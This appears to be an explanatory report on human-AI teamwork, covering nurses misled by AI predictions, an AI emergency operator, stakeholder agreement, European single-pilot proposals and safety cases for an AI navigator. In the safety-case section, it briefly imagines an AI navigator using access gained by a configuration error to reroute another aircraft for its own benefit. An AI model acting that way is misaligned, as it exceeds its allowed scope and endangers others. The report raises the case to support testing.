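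Colleagues also influence each other's trust in an AI teammate. In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI system, asking how trust and distrust spread. This matters for safety when two people are supposed to check the same system. If the photographer trusts the AI navigator only because the pilot does, the crew has only one independent opinion of it.

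### Nurses and misleading predictions

In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University describe their experiment on how much a wrong AI prediction can damage human judgment. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who later had an emergency and low for those who did not.

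Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI help, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention (shown as a percentage), with AI annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition, and with both the prediction and the annotations. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so they never had to depend on the AI for that information.

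When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 per cent worse. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. A fall of 100 per cent would remove the gap, and a fall of 120 per cent would reverse it, so that participants were slightly less concerned about the patients in danger than about the rest.

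Morey and colleagues report that the worst results came from patients whom nurses assessed without difficulty on their own but the algorithm struggled with. When the screen showed a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. The nurses and the algorithm had complementary strengths in principle, but misleading predictions kept the nurses from using theirs.

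Further analysis by Morey and colleagues suggests that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and that seeing the prediction changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not think the participants were lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the AI. If this analysis is right, telling nurses to "stay critical" would not help much, since they may already believe they are.

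An average could hide this damage. As a rough illustration, suppose good predictions bring a gain of 60 per cent, bad ones bring a loss of 110 per cent, and nine predictions in ten are good. The average change would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110, a gain of 43 per cent. The hospital would see a large improvement, even though one patient in ten received a worse assessment than a nurse would have made alone. Morey and colleagues therefore want developers to test people and AI together and to report separate results for when the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

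The experiment is large for its field. Most of the group's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. Its results are weaker evidence about experts, because all but 12 participants were students, mostly undergraduates. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and Morey and colleagues argue from other studies that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Still, participants read records remotely, so they could not examine the patient, ask a colleague or look again in ten minutes, as an experienced intensive care nurse could at the bedside.

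The AI was an assistant with no authority, and the nurses could ignore its predictions. This makes the result more worrying for anyone who expects people to stay in control because the AI ranks below them.

### An AI system that answers an emergency call

In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system that directed people giving first aid. Between February and April 2024, 25 students and staff at an American university, none with formal first-aid training, entered a cubicle one at a time and found a mannequin with a deep shoulder wound that pumped fake blood. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered by voice as an emergency-call operator. The researchers had told it to give "authoritative, lifesaving instruction" in fewer than 30 words at a time and always to ask a follow-up question.

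Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5. They looked at whether the participant found the right wound, covered it with cloth or gauze, pressed firmly and kept pressing until the end. Only five participants scored 3 or more, which the researchers counted as success. Eleven scored 2 and nine scored 1.

The AI led the conversations. It gave a command in 74 per cent of its turns, and no participant gave it one. Participants asked a question in 11 per cent of their turns. The AI's instructions varied from caller to caller. It told 96 per cent of participants to apply pressure and 92 per cent to use a cloth, but only 72 per cent to keep the pressure up. It told about half to move the victim's body and a fifth to use or look for a tourniquet, steps that can cause harm in the wrong situation.

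In one published conversation, the AI made a worse mistake. It asked whether the victim was conscious and breathing, and the caller said no. The AI didn't ask which of the two she meant, and it gave no instructions for a person who has stopped breathing. It moved on to the wound. At the end it told her to stay on the line until help arrived, then said goodbye. She scored 2 for first aid and said afterwards that the AI "gave good advice".

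Participants trusted the AI about equally whether or not they had succeeded. On a scale from 5 to 25, the average trust rating was 18 among the five who succeeded and 18.6 among the others. The participant with the best first-aid score gave the AI 14, and the only one to give it 25 had the lowest possible first-aid score. Several who failed said that the advice had worked. They could not have known otherwise, because nobody told them how well they were treating the wound. One described the AI's manner rather than its accuracy, calling it "calm and reassuring".

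Professionals can misjudge an AI's help too. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by METR in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Those tools are out of date, but the developers' mistake was in judging their own work.

Bad instructions do not explain all 20 failures. Participants who failed had received nearly the same instructions as those who succeeded, and 95 per cent of them had heard that they should apply pressure. They accepted the AI's lead but did not carry out the steps well enough, and the AI, which could only hear them, could not see this. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a human operator would have done better, or whether people would have been more critical of an AI that only advised them.

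Newer systems give much better instructions. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches people through resuscitation. The agent scored 100 per cent on checklists of correct instructions in simulations and beat human dispatchers in every comparison based on recordings of real calls. According to the Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor*, general-purpose models handled the basic steps well but missed elements of high-quality resuscitation, so the researchers based ChatCPR on dispatchers' training materials.

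For an untrained caller, this kind of progress matters more than calibrated trust. Someone who knows nothing about first aid has little basis for overruling an operator, human or artificial, and will usually do best to obey, so the system has to be trustworthy before the call. But a checklist of instructions doesn't measure what the caller physically does, and Grace and colleagues' results suggest that this can go wrong even when most of the instructions are right. The ChatCPR researchers say that real-world trials are still necessary.

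### Whether higher status makes people less critical

Grace and colleagues conclude that people tend to defer to an AI system that has a structured role, such as emergency operator, especially when it speaks with authority. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the AI had the same role and much the same manner with every participant. Untrained people in an emergency might have obeyed a hesitant assistant just as readily.

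Other evidence suggests that an AI's influence can differ widely from its formal status. The AI in Morey and colleagues' experiment had no authority, yet its predictions outweighed the nurses' and students' own judgment. In the Stockholm breast-screening trial, the AI was an equal first reader, but radiologists dismissed most of what it alone had flagged. One difference is that the radiologists also had two colleagues' opinions, while each nurse or student had none. An AI's influence may therefore depend more on what other opinions people have available than on its rank.

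There are still reasons to expect people to criticize an AI less when it has higher status. A busy pilot who must justify every departure from the AI navigator's limits will depart from them less often. If the navigator acts without approval, the pilot may stop judging altitude independently and then have nothing to compare the navigator's limits with.

The effect on accuracy could be positive or negative. In the 90-case example, suppose the operator gives the AI equal authority, and the user, who previously checked everything, becomes more reluctant to overrule it. The user now corrects only two of its ten errors instead of five, but overturns only one right answer instead of nine. The score rises from 86 to 91, while uncorrected AI errors rise from five to eight. A manager who looked only at the score would conclude that the change had worked, even though it may have made the team more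 dangerous if those errors can be fatal.

Researchers could test whether an AI's rank affects how people respond to its advice by giving every group the same system with the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Some groups would have it as an assistant, and others as an equal whose decisions stand unless somebody objects. The researchers should vary its tone separately, to distinguish the effect of rank from that of a confident tone. They should also report how often people rejected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice, because an overall score combines the two.

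### Explanations, confidence displays and training

In Morey and colleagues' experiment, adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. An explanation should in principle help people reject bad advice by letting them see that the reasons are weak, but Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

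Annotations without a prediction had similar but weaker effects on performance, both helpful and harmful. A hospital that fears rare, serious errors might therefore prefer an AI system that highlights worrying data and leaves the decision to the nurse, even though the benefit would be smaller when the AI is right. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggested that explanations may also work better when people later learn the correct answer. The experiment did not test an AI system that can answer questions about its reasons.

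Grace and colleagues propose showing a confidence score or prompting the user to double-check a step, but they did not test either. A confidence score helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the AI with 90 right answers marks 20 cases as uncertain, including 8 of its 10 errors. The user from the earlier example, who corrects half the errors and overturns a tenth of the right answers, checks only those 20. On average, the user corrects 4 errors and overturns 1.2 right answers, for a score of about 93 instead of 86.

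If the AI picked the 20 cases at random, they would contain only 2 errors on average. The user would gain 1 case and lose 1.8, scoring about 89, compared with 90 from always following the AI. Showing GPT-5-mini's confidence in Xu and colleagues' experiment would have been close to picking cases at random. Participants in Morey and colleagues' experiment already saw a percentage, so showing people a number is not enough to make them cautious.

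The evidence for training also falls short of its promise. According to Ohio State University's account of the experiment, good AI performance and brief training are not enough to keep patients safe. The account does not establish what longer joint training could do, in which people and the AI system practise together as a dog and its handler do. Morey and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on helping professionals recognise and recover from unexpected failures, because testing and repair cannot remove them all.

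People learn slowly from ordinary experience how often an AI makes mistakes. Someone who works through ten cases with an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing no errors. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no errors in a hundred cases is still about 37 per cent. Training would have to include deliberate failures, such as an AI navigator sending a plausible but fatal altitude limit, and trainers would have to tell the crew afterwards which failures they missed. The crew would also have to repeat the training whenever the developer updated the system.

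## Whose agreement an equal role requires

Suppose tests show that the AI navigator sets safer altitude limits than the pilot would, and the operator gives it the final say on altitude. The pilot then has to fly within limits they can't reject, and people who live under the flight path depend on a machine they have never heard of. The tests don't show whether the operator should have asked the pilot or the residents first.

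### Consultation, acceptance, consent and agreement

People can stand in four different relations to a decision like this one.

| Relation | Meaning | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The decision-maker asks people for their views before deciding | None, unless the decision-maker has a change of mind |
| Acceptance | People are willing to work with the system or live with it, whether or not anyone asked them | No formal effect, but people may avoid or obstruct the system |
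| Consent | A person permits something that affects them, knowing what it involves and being free to refuse | Stops the plan for that person |
| Agreement | Several parties settle the same terms and undertake to keep them | Stops the plan, or at least the disputed term, for everyone |

An operator can consult the pilot and then overrule every objection. The pilot may accept the navigator only because jobs are scarce. The crew and the operator may agree on every detail even though nobody under the flight path has consented to the risk. Consent and agreement mean little if people don't understand the navigator's weaknesses or would lose their jobs by refusing.

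### The parties and the terms

At least six groups have a stake in the navigator's new authority. The pilot and the photographer would work within its limits and take over when it failed. People on the ground and in other aircraft would be at risk from its errors. The operator, as employer, would assign the new duties and keep any savings. The developer knows most about the software's weaknesses and decides when to update it. An insurer would pay for some of the damage, and could make the role unaffordable by raising its premiums. A regulator can forbid the role, and often has to represent people who are absent from the discussion.

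All of them would have to agree on at least six terms, because a general statement that they "support" the navigator would be of little use. The table gives possible contents for each term.

| Term | Possible content for the AI navigator |
|---|---|
| Role | It has the final say on minimum altitude, and the pilot has the final say on everything else |
| Limits | It has this authority only by day and only over ground the operator has mapped |
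| Who prevails in a disagreement | Its figure stands unless the pilot can see an obstacle |
| Evidence required | It passes an agreed number of test flights, including some with faulty map data |
| Who answers for harm | The operator pays for damage on the ground, and the pilot doesn't answer for a limit there was no time to check |
| Withdrawal | The pilot can suspend the role at once, and every software update suspends it until new tests |

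The parties would care about different terms. The pilot would worry most about who prevails in a disagreement and who is responsible for harm, while people on the ground would worry most about the limits and the evidence. The developer might object to the rule on withdrawal, because each improvement to the software would temporarily remove the navigator from its role.

### The argument for agreement first

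The case for settling these terms before an AI system takes up an equal role has four steps.

1. An equal role for an AI system moves risks and duties onto other people.
2. People who bear new risks or duties have a claim to a say in the arrangement.
3. A team whose members reject the arrangement coordinates badly.
4. The people affected should therefore agree to the arrangement before it starts.

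Risks and duties usually shift when the AI gains authority or replaces somebody. When a Stockholm hospital replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with AI, staff expected the remaining radiologist to feel more pressure. A shift is less likely when the AI gets only an equal say in discussion, because colleagues have to do little more than listen. The role can also remove risks. Some women are better off because the AI finds a cancer that a second radiologist would have missed.

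The claim to a say is moral, and "a say" can mean anything from a hearing to a veto. Employers change people's duties every day without their agreement, and most people think this is fair within limits. The claim is stronger when the possible harm is more serious and the person has less control over it. A nurse who might have to explain a death to a coroner has a stronger claim than a photographer who has to learn a new menu.

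The step about coordination is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is thin. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) warns that clinicians who don't trust an AI system may not use it or may work against it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists rejection by users, for example over the threat of job losses, as one of three main reasons why AI tools never get from research into service. Neither paper measured how well teams coordinated. Researchers could test this by letting half of their crews negotiate the navigator's authority and imposing the same terms on the other half. Even a clear result would show only that team members need to accept the arrangement, and would give no reason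 to seek agreement from the people under the flight path.

The steps of the argument therefore do not fully support its conclusion. They support seeking agreement from the people who work beside the system or would answer for its errors, and giving some say to everyone else at risk, but not giving every stakeholder a veto.

### Interviews about an AI infusion pump

Sujan and colleagues' interviews show which terms are likely to cause trouble. Between May and November 2019, they spoke to 26 people about an AI infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Thirteen were staff at an English hospital with a 16-bed intensive care unit, four had been patients at the hospital, five developed technology, and four worked in regulation or standards.

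All of them considered the same patient, a 68-year-old with diabetes and sepsis who needed insulin. At the time, a nurse checked about 70 pieces of information by hand, started the pump and adjusted it after blood sugar tests. In an automated version, the pump would read barcodes, program itself and start without a person's final confirmation. An autonomous version would also choose the treatment protocol, measure blood sugar continuously and change the dose itself within fixed limits, so it would have the authority over dosing that the nurse has now.

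The groups agreed on a good deal. Some people in each group thought AI could reduce errors, such as a tired nurse miscalculating a dose. Participants widely agreed that staff would need to learn about AI, and clinicians stressed that they would also have to keep the skills to manage without it. Developers and regulators thought existing safety practice for medical devices was a good starting point, and one participant estimated that about 80 per cent of it would apply to AI.

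Participants disagreed about whether the pump would save time. Several expected it to free nurses for other work, but an intensive care nurse said it would save only seconds, because nurses check the pumps while looking at and talking to the patient. All four patients valued the nurses' company, and one doubted they could live with machines continuously, however well the machines worked. A hospital might count fewer bedside visits as a benefit, but these patients would miss the visits.

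Developers and regulators disagreed about software that keeps learning after approval. One developer said regulators liked a static system and needed a change of culture. Regulators conceded that approval would have to become more iterative, but they wanted the AI to learn in batches, with strict version control, and wanted developers to prove their competence. As a compromise, developers suggested that the two sides define in advance how far the software could change before it needed new approval. An agreed limit like this gives each side something it wants, and both can tell when the developer has exceeded it.

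People in more than one group worried about blame. A hospital employee and a developer expected clinicians to be held responsible by default. A nurse imagined a patient dying because the pump had stopped giving a drug without warning, and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" Several participants thought the pump's electronic log would help investigators because it would be more complete than human memory. But some also feared that manufacturers would drag out an investigation to protect their reputation, and a developer pointed out that training data might be too valuable to share freely.

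The exact limit on the pump's authority may be the hardest term to settle. A member of the hospital's education staff imagined a plan to give one or two millilitres of insulin an hour, with a maximum of four. If the patient's blood sugar is still very high 15 minutes after the pump reaches four, should the pump go up to six, eight or twelve, and when should it call for help? Everyone can agree that the pump should have limits and still disagree about this one, and the patient's life may depend on it.

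One patient thought many people would accept a new technology simply because the National Health Service had approved it. A hospital shouldn't treat that acceptance as agreement, since such people would accept bad terms as readily as good ones.

The interviews come from one hospital and from developers and regulators in the same country, and they predate current AI. Participants had to imagine the pump, since none of them had used it. Sujan and colleagues interviewed them separately, so nobody had to compromise. The results are better evidence of which terms are disputed than of whether the parties could settle them.

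In a later project, researchers let doctors try an arrangement before giving their opinion of it. Working under an arrangement for even one consultation gives a doctor a better idea of what they would be agreeing to. The University of York's *Doctor Says No* describes 63 simulated consultations in which doctors and actors playing patients discussed insulin treatment or a caesarean section, with advice from a simulated AI system. The researchers varied how the AI took part, for instance by having the patient talk to it before seeing the doctor. They also met regularly with a panel of patient representatives and asked outside clinicians to review whether the resulting decisions were reasonable.

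### A survey of aviation professionals

In a larger survey, EASA (2025), the European aviation regulator, asked aviation professionals across Europe whether they would accept eight imagined uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, just above the middle of the scale, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses.

The second figure could reflect very different patterns of opinion. If each person had a 13 per cent chance of rejecting each use, independently of the others, every use would have a few opponents and about two-thirds of people would reject at least one (1 − 0.87⁸ ≈ 0.67). The figure would be the same if two-thirds rejected one particular use and nobody objected to the other seven, but then developers should drop that use and could go ahead with the rest. Developers can't use an average over all eight to decide about any one of them.

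The respondents' main concerns closely match the terms of an agreement. They mentioned accountability, data protection, possible effects on safety and the limits of AI performance. They also feared that people would lose their skills if AI took over tasks. A strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision by EASA and national authorities, although EASA itself asked them. Many professionals therefore seem willing to accept an AI system only if someone other than its developer or their employer checks it.

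Recent interviews in other workplaces also suggest that people's opinions depend on which power they would be giving up. Users of the workplace agent that Qadri and colleagues studied in 2026 disagreed about whether it should criticise people, but many thought it should earn its freedom to act. The survey covered only professionals, so it does not show what passengers would accept.

### Three objections

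Agreement does not show that a system is safe. A crew, an operator and an insurer could all agree to a navigator that causes crashes. In Grace and colleagues' first-aid experiment, people trusted the AI about equally whether or not they had treated the wound properly, so willingness to go along with a system is poor evidence of its quality.

This is a good objection to anyone who offers agreement instead of test results. But agreement is relevant to whether it is fair to impose the risk that remains after testing. Even a very safe navigator will sometimes be wrong, and no test can determine who should bear the resulting harm. The parties can also make their agreement depend on the tests. If they agree in advance on how many errors are acceptable, the operator can't lower the standard after disappointing results.

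A more serious problem is that a unanimity rule lets any group block a safer system. Suppose six groups each independently approve 90 per cent of good proposals. All six will approve only about 53 per cent of them (0.9⁶), so nearly half will fail. Delay also causes harm. If a new pump would prevent 20 serious dosing errors a year, a two-year dispute over adopting it would result in 40 preventable errors.

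Not everybody agreed to the existing arrangement either. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in the NHS, and studies that found errors in giving a drug were five times more likely when the dose was intravenous. The patients who suffer from these errors never consented to manual pumps. A veto therefore protects people from the new system's risks but leaves them exposed to the existing ones.

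Giving each group a veto only over terms that place a serious new burden on its own members would avoid much of this problem. Nurses could refuse responsibility for dose changes they had no chance to see, and the hospital would have to change that term or do without the pump. They could not reject the pump on the grounds that it might lead to fewer jobs, though they could bargain over that separately. Somebody would still have to decide which burdens are serious, and a regulator or arbitrator would be a better judge than any of the parties.

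The third objection is that some people at risk can't be asked. An intensive care patient may be unconscious, and the people under a flight path change from hour to hour. Former patients or residents can speak for them, as the patient panel did in the York project. But representatives may differ from the people they stand for; a panel of former intensive care patients, for example, includes only people who survived.

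Considering whether people would agree to the system if asked can test whether its terms are reasonable, but it can't replace their actual consent. It seems more honest to say that people who can't be asked have a claim to protection instead. Doctors treat unconscious patients according to their interests, without pretending to have their agreement. For an AI system, this means that somebody independent should examine the risk on behalf of those who can't be asked and have the power to refuse.

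### What the law requires

No general law makes an AI system's role depend on the agreement of everyone it affects, and most of the relevant rules require something weaker. The EU's 1989 directive on safety and health at work requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect workers' safety, but it does not give them a veto. Doctors usually need a patient's consent to treatment, except in emergencies, but they do not generally need consent for every piece of software that helps them plan it.

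Germany's Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the consent of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A rule of this kind might cover a pump that recorded how quickly each nurse answered its alarms, but not one that recorded only doses.

The claim that all stakeholders should agree before an AI system gets an equal role is therefore mostly about what fairness and good teamwork require. An employer can usually ignore it without breaking the law. Regulators also tend to consult stakeholders without requiring their agreement. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, which sets out how the agency would write rules for airliners with one pilot at the controls, provides for a public consultation and a group of experts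 to help the agency.

### The second airline pilot

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed two ways to relax this requirement. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

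Under both proposals, while the second pilot slept, the aircraft's systems, perhaps with help from the ground, would have to do parts of that pilot's job by checking the first pilot's decisions, reducing the workload and detecting if the first pilot collapsed. The proposals therefore depend on machines being interchangeable with a human colleague for part of the job and part of the flight, though neither would make the automation a pilot's equal in general.

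Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the cruise arrangement, and that such flights could start in 2027 or 2028 if the manufacturers succeeded. Airbus said its new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit". The manufacturers argue that, once they add further systems, procedures and training, aircraft already have enough automation to allow long periods with one pilot.

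EASA required the arrangement to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. It commissioned a study from researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, who reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments in which one pilot flew alone for up to 150 minutes. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared the cruise arrangement with normal flights, task by task.

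| What a second pilot does | What the researchers found about replacing it |
|---|---|
| Notices illness or confusion | A colleague took about 90 seconds on average in an earlier simulation, and no single instrument can yet detect every form of incapacity |
| Checks decisions | Systems could check some predictable tasks but not all, and one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion until the colleague came back |
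| Helps a colleague stay alert | 80 per cent of crews in one experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep |
| Takes over quickly | Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes |
| Allows a toilet break | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, less than the 150 minutes planned |

Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with a simulated engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Pilots in the same experiment rated their workload while flying alone as comfortable or lower.

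Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. This conclusion is about the state of the evidence and doesn't estimate how many more accidents would happen. Part of the evidence was missing because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several key systems, including those meant to detect a sick pilot and to brief a pilot returning from rest. The researchers therefore could not estimate how well these systems would work. When a developer withholds such details, nobody else can agree on whether the evidence is good enough.

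The study also shows that the need for acceptance can limit a design's safety. Sensors that record a pilot's heart or brain activity might detect some illnesses sooner, but the researchers ruled them out because pilots would probably not accept them. Their reluctance is understandable, since an employer might use the data for other purposes. An agreement on who may see the data could therefore improve safety as much as a better sensor would.

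The consultations reported in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) included regulators, airlines, air traffic controllers, air navigation companies, three manufacturers and two pilots' federations, but no organisation representing passengers or cabin crew. Yet one proposed safeguard would give cabin crew the new safety duty of entering the cockpit regularly, perhaps every 15 minutes, to check that the pilot was well.

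The consultations were also small. The group met in three online workshops of three hours each, with 11, 10 and 8 outside experts. The researchers had planned to finish with a public event for at least 50 participants, but held a restricted one with 28. EASA decided that they should not present the project at public conferences because the subject was so sensitive. These consultations can't count as the agreement of the people at risk, though they may have been a reasonable way to run a study, since informed insiders can give better technical advice than a large public meeting. A proposed rule would still have to go through EASA's public consultation procedure.

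Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, argues that new technology must improve safety, not just maintain it, and that safety suffers when economic gain comes first. Its standard of evidence is therefore higher than EASA's. FLYER magazine reported that, after the study came out, the association said the idea had stalled for the time being.

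Opposition spread beyond pilots in December 2026, when the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign by two pilots' organisations, bringing in cabin crew, ground staff, controllers and engineers. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the US-based Air Line Pilots Association, argues that a second pilot can catch a colleague's mistakes, help with the workload in an emergency and fly the aircraft if the colleague falls ill. He adds that passengers did not agree to lose that protection.

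The unions' interest in pilots' jobs doesn't make their reasons wrong. Rutten and colleagues identified checking and incapacity as two of the main weaknesses. The unions' claim that the purpose is to cut costs is harder to assess. The researchers expected little saving if the limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same, but they also described the aim as using fewer pilots on long flights.

Ambrosi's remark about passengers is true but proves less than it seems to, because passengers never agreed to the present arrangement either, and most leave such matters to the regulator. They could give real consent more easily than an unconscious patient, though, because airlines could tell them when they book that one pilot would be alone for part of the flight. Those who objected could choose another airline, at least while some still flew with two pilots, but people on the ground would have no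 such choice.

As of December 2026, two pilots remain the rule. In January 2025, EASA moved its decision on the cruise arrangement from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expected that some of Airbus's automation projects might stay at the research stage for years because regulators did not support them. Work on AI in the cockpit continues, though, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA is moving toward AI requirements for particular areas of aviation.

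The US aviation regulator has ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain business jets, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. The exemption affected about 1,250 aircraft. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) reports that the reasons included fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the operating conditions. These jets are not airliners, and the case is not evidence about newer automation, but it shows why an agreement needs a term on withdrawal and a way to check whether people are keeping to its limits.

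Under a rule of unanimity, the unions' opposition would already have settled the European dispute. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight, and no test result could change that position. Under the narrower rule, the unions could still refuse particular terms, such as holding a lone pilot responsible for a mistake that only a colleague could have caught. They could not block the arrangement itself if a regulator found it at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

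EASA wants manufacturers to prove the new systems in normal flights with two pilots before it considers removing one. This step should be easier for all sides to accept. Pilots would see how often the systems catch a real mistake or raise a false alarm, and passengers would keep the protection they have now. But these flights can't show how well a pilot copes after two hours alone, so manufacturers would still need long simulator trials and would have to give outside researchers the details they have so far withheld.

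## Safety evidence and responsibility for an equal role

Before an operator gives an AI navigator the final say on altitude, someone has to show that the crew will be safe enough with the navigator in that role. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case also gives the crew, the operator and the regulator a specific argument to agree on or reject.

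### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this pump will not give a dangerous dose of insulin on this ward". The evidence might be 10,000 simulated doses, none of them dangerous. The argument links the evidence to the claim with reasons to expect the good simulation results to hold on the ward. Whoever makes the case has to state its assumptions, such as that the simulated patients were as ill as the real ones, so that a critic can challenge them.

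*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm" caused by the use of AI. Engineers can estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, but whether the risk is acceptable is a social question. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help answer it. For example, engineers can use a safety case to show people living under a flight path how much risk they would bear and how confident the engineers are in that figure, but not to determine how much risk those people should bear.

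Habli describes two features of AI that make safety cases harder to write. One is the gap between what people want from a system and the specification its developers work to. "Keep the aircraft safely above the ground" is too vague to test, so developers might use a testable requirement such as "stay at least 150 metres above every mapped obstacle near the route". The other is opacity, meaning that engineers often can't trace why an AI system produced a particular output.

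Both problems are worse for general-purpose models. Their developers often avoid committing to a specific purpose, and companies that use the models usually can't examine the training data. An operator whose navigator runs on a language model would therefore have to argue that it is safe mainly from tests of its behaviour and from safeguards around it, such as a simple separate program that rejects any altitude limit below the height of the mapped terrain.

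### A safety case for the navigator

Suppose the operator wants the navigator to have the final say on minimum altitude, by day and over mapped ground, unless the pilot can see an obstacle. The main claim would be that the crew is no more likely to hit something than when the pilot sets the limits. That claim needs at least six supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Who has to satisfy it |
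|---|---|---|
| Competence: in the stated conditions, at most 10 limits in a million are dangerously low | Simulated and real flights over varied ground | The AI alone |
| Handover: when the navigator gives up the role, the pilot takes over before the aircraft is in danger | Simulator trials with busy, tired and unsuspecting pilots | The whole team |
| Disagreement: both members know whose altitude stands, and keep to the rule under pressure | Staged disagreements, including some in which the pilot sees a real obstacle | The whole team |
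| Detection: somebody or something notices a dangerous limit in time | Errors that testers insert on purpose | Partly the AI, partly the team |
| Monitoring: the operator notices if errors become more common in service | Flight logs, reports of near misses, regular audits | The operator and the developer |
| Withdrawal: the pilot or operator can suspend the role at any time, and the crew can finish the flight without it | Drills in which the role ends without warning | The whole team and the operator |

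Only the claim about competence is about the AI alone, and even this claim applies only under specified conditions, which engineers call the system's operating domain. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, cite a study in which an AI system classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians when the images resembled its training data, but its performance dropped significantly on other images. Similarly, an AI navigator's good performance over farmland in daylight is little evidence that it will perform well over mountains at night.

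An AI agent can also leave its operating domain by its own actions. For example, if a configuration error gave it access to air traffic systems, the navigator could alter another aircraft's route to clear its own. Testers should check whether an agent stays within its assigned scope even when a technical barrier fails.

A small calculation shows why the claims about the team matter as much as the navigator's competence. Suppose 10 limits in a million are dangerously low. The navigator recognises that something is wrong in 9 of these cases and hands control to the pilot, who takes over successfully 95 per cent of the time. In the remaining case the navigator notices nothing, and the pilot has an even chance of catching the error. The expected number of uncorrected dangers per million limits is:

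9 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Nearly half of the remaining danger comes from failed handovers. If the developer improves the navigator so that it recognises 99 per cent of its dangerous errors instead of 90, the remaining danger is 9.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.55. The navigator now misses a tenth as many errors, but the danger has fallen by only 43 per cent because the pilot still fails to take over in one handover out of 20. Further improvements to the navigator's self-checks would barely reduce the danger until the operator improved the handover.

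The calculation also optimistically assumes that the pilot's chance of catching an error stays the same. Pilots who have learned that the navigator nearly always warns them may look out of the window less. Designers can partly allow for this inattention. In one self-driving car project that Preston and colleagues reviewed, researchers trained a neural network to predict how quickly a driver would react, which helped the car determine whether the driver could take over. A navigator could use a similar prediction to hand over earlier to an overloaded pilot.

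A single fault can defeat several checks. If a new radio mast is missing from the map, the navigator sets its limit too low, and neither its self-check nor a pilot who consults the same map catches the error. The case for safety is much stronger if one check uses separate information, such as a radar that measures the distance to the ground and to obstacles ahead.

In their review of 104 studies, Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments in which an update that made an AI system more accurate could make the team perform worse. Users had learned when the old version tended to fail, and the new version failed in different places. Even if an updated navigator scores better by itself, the operator therefore can't assume that earlier evidence on handover and disagreement still applies.

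### Hazard analysis for an infusion pump

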